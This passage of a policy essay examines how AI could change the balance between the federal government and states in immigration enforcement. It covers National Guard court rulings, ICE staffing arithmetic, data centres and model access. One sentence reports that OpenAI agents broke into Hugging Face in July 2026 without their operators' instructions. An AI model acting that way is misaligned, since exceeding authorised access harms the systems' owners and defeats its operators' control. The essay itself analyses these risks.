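Florida and Texas have the most agreements with ICE. Their deputies free ICE's own officers to go to places such as Chicago. Cooperative states therefore reduce a refusing state's leverage even without AI.

### The National Guard rulings

If staffing were the only real limit, a president with enough soldiers could ignore the states. The disputes over the National Guard tested this. Each governor commands their state's Guard, made up mostly of part-time soldiers, unless the president lawfully calls it into federal service.

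In June 2025 President Trump took control of about 4,000 California Guard members against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes and sent them to Los Angeles, along with 700 Marines, during protests against immigration raids. He relied on a rarely used statute that applies when there is a rebellion or when the president cannot execute the law with "regular forces". Judge Charles Breyer blocked the deployment, but a Ninth Circuit panel let it continue and told courts to defer heavily to the president.

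In September Breyer ruled that the troops had also broken the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law. The troops had set up security perimeters and traffic blockades for immigration officers (Fitzgerald 2025, *Federal judge rules Trump's use of National Guard in L.A. was illegal*).

Trump then tried the same approach in Portland and Chicago. Guard members from Texas arrived in Illinois in early October, showing that the president could bring soldiers from a willing state into an unwilling one. Judge April Perry stopped the Illinois deployment, finding no sign that civilian authority had failed (CBS News' *Supreme Court says Trump can't deploy National Guard to Chicago*).

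On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to leave her order in place. The Court read "regular forces" as the standing army, so the government had to identify an authority for soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and the majority found that it had not (WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025)). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the president has inherent power to protect federal officers and buildings, and may use the Guard to do it.

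A week later, the administration stopped trying to keep control of California's Guard. Trump announced that troops would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said they might return in a "much different and stronger form" (Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026)).

On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit panel that had first let the Los Angeles deployment continue ruled two to one that the deployment had been unlawful. A Trump appointee joined the majority. The judges held that a rebellion means an armed, organized uprising against the government as a whole, and that nothing close to one had occurred (Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026)).

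The president had the troops and still withdrew them, so the limit was legal as well as practical. It was also slow, since soldiers remained in Los Angeles for about six months and a final ruling from the appeals court took sixteen months. The decisions do not cover the Insurrection Act, a broader law that Trump did not use, and they do not stop governors who want to help. Lonsdorf (2025) reported in *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission* that minutes after the Supreme Court ruled, Louisiana's governor said he would send hundreds of Guard members into New Orleans.

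AI could weaken this kind of legal limit by letting the government act faster than courts. If a judge orders soldiers out of a city months after they arrive, the order still ends their operation there. But if an agency can copy a state's records in an afternoon, it will already have most of what it wanted by the time a judge orders it to stop.

### How able and obedient are AI agents?

Rozenshtein's best example of AI replacing staff is Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program in which he says 20 people now do desk work that once took 2,000. In December 2025 he estimated that AI agents could work alone for five to fifteen minutes. A year later they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his claim about AI's ability is stronger now than when he made it.

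It is less certain that the government can use such agents well. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith told Rozenshtein he was very skeptical that it would have the competence within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that a model would not control the whole executive branch by then, but he expects progress in narrower tasks. He says it would already be easy to build a system that scores every asylum application as generously or harshly as the president likes. He thinks making a president even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal, so small gains would be enough for his argument.

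The claim that AI will be obedient is the weakest of the claims. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not following their operators' instructions. Goldsmith also doubts that a model could predict what a president wants when the president's own views keep changing. Rozenshtein answers that AI only has to follow the president's wishes better than human officials do, and that it will be most useful in routine decisions that no political appointee has time to supervise. Much of what federal agencies want from states is routine, such as checking a record or reporting a release date.

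An AI agent's mistakes are also a poor substitute for a clerk's refusal. A clerk who refuses an unlawful order spares its target, while a faulty agent may pick the wrong person. AI designed to refuse illegal instructions, which some scholars call law-following AI, would be a better substitute. Rozenshtein notes that nobody yet knows quite how to build it, and Congress would probably have to require it.

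A company could refuse to let an agency use its model for surveillance, but the agency could turn to a model that anyone can download and run. Rozenshtein points out that the Department of Government Efficiency used such a model, Meta's Llama, to sort federal employees' emails, which Meta could not have stopped.

### What states would still control

States run elections, and no federal program can certify a state's result. In 2020, state officials therefore had a power the president could not exercise for them. Federal officials might still use AI to influence the vote itself through tailored government messages, or to produce long lists of voters to challenge.

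State prosecutors and courts can sometimes act against federal abuses. The president cannot pardon a state crime, though federal officers generally have immunity when they reasonably carry out lawful duties. But a prosecutor has to charge a person, and O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that an AI system could do damage online without revealing that the government was behind it. As software replaces officers, investigators will more often have to work out who gave the software its instructions.

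Local police matter even to an operation that does not ask them to make immigration arrests. Homan said in Minneapolis that a full withdrawal depended on local police continuing to cooperate and on fewer attacks on his officers. He also asked the city's police chief to clear protesters' roadblocks. If local police had done nothing, federal officers would have had to clear the streets as well as make arrests.

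### Land, power and water

AI also depends on data centres, which need land, electricity and cooling water. David Beier, a former White House adviser, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that states have decades of experience regulating these resources and that Congress should not take that authority from them. Virginia became a data centre hub partly because its regulators worked with the industry. Beier wants states to protect residents' bills and water supplies, but the same powers might let a state slow the growth of AI that the federal government uses.

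Refusing to allow new data centres would be a clumsy check on surveillance. A company refused permission in one state can build in another, and a face search run in Texas works just as well on a photograph taken in Oregon. Refusal also does nothing about existing data centres, and it slows AI for hospitals and schools as well as for ICE. If a state singled out data centres that serve federal agencies, it would probably lose in court for discriminating against the federal government. Congress could also override state siting rules.

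States would have more leverage if many acted together, or if a few hosted most of the computing power. Even then, the leverage would take effect over years, as demand outgrew the existing data centres, and could not stop an operation already under way.

### Could AI make small governments stronger?

A small city may have one lawyer and nobody who can audit a database. AI could help such a city more than it helps a federal department that already has thousands of specialists. The police chief of Elm Grove, Wisconsin, could not have reviewed the millions of alleged outside searches of the village's license plate cameras, but software could sort them in minutes and flag the ones that look like immigration searches. Washington State could use a similar tool to detect when a blocked federal agency starts querying driver records under a new code.

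AI may also help with legal work. The Democratic attorneys general who fought the Guard deployments had begun preparing before Trump was re-elected, and stayed in nearly constant contact as they worked out what an obscure statute meant (KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle* (2026)). California and Illinois have large legal departments that can do this kind of work. With AI, a county attorney could compare a new federal grant agreement with last year's and draft an objection the same afternoon.

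The federal government will use the same tools, but equal improvement on both sides may still help the weaker side more. To win a case, a city needs a sound brief filed on time, not as many lawyers as the Justice Department has. If AI lets a city meet that standard when it previously could not, the city gains more than the department, which could already write sound briefs and now writes them faster.

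But software cannot give the city a legal right it lacks, or recover names and reasons that the vendor has removed from a log. A state can also use its new capacity against its own residents.

### Who gets the strongest models

Small governments gain only if they can use good models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. States have no similar arrangement. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois entitle those states to reports about models but not to early access.

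A month's head start matters little for work such as processing benefit claims, because an agency needs far longer than that to reorganize it. It could matter in computer security, where a federal agency might find a flaw in a state's systems before the state had a comparable tool to look for it. The gap would be much more serious if developers kept their best models off the market and let only federal agencies use them, because states could then neither buy those models nor test what they can do.

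The federal government also has more money to spend on AI than states do. The Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025 alone, according to Rozenshtein. States can reduce their dependence by sharing the cost of a system or by running downloadable models on their own computers. Those models may be less capable than the newest commercial ones, but a state that already has a copy can keep using it without permission from a federal agency or a vendor.

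### Two imaginary governments

A central government might know where everyone lives and works but have only 10,000 officers and no help from local police. If a team of nine officers makes one arrest a day, the government can arrest about 1,100 people a day. Arresting a million people would take some 900 days, even with unlimited room to hold them, so local refusal would still protect most of them for a long time.

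Local refusal does not protect a small group of targets. A central government with perfect data could identify a thousand opposition organizers and arrest them in a day. It could also impose penalties that need no officers, such as stopping federal benefits, revoking passports or sending automatic fines. A state's refusal to help would have little effect on any of these actions.

A government might instead have a million AI agents and the same 10,000 officers, but no state records. The agents could work out probable addresses from federal files, commercial databases and social media, but they would often be wrong about people who leave few records. If one address in five is wrong, officers have to make five visits for every four arrests, and one of those visits sends an armed team to the wrong door.

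Withholding records therefore also takes officers' time. In the earlier staffing example, ICE needed 9,000 officers to make 1,000 arrests a day without help from jails. If one address in five were wrong, it would need 11,250, about twice the 5,400 it needed with local help. Software that freed officers from all desk work would put 9,000 of them in the field, and they would make 800 arrests a day at that error rate.
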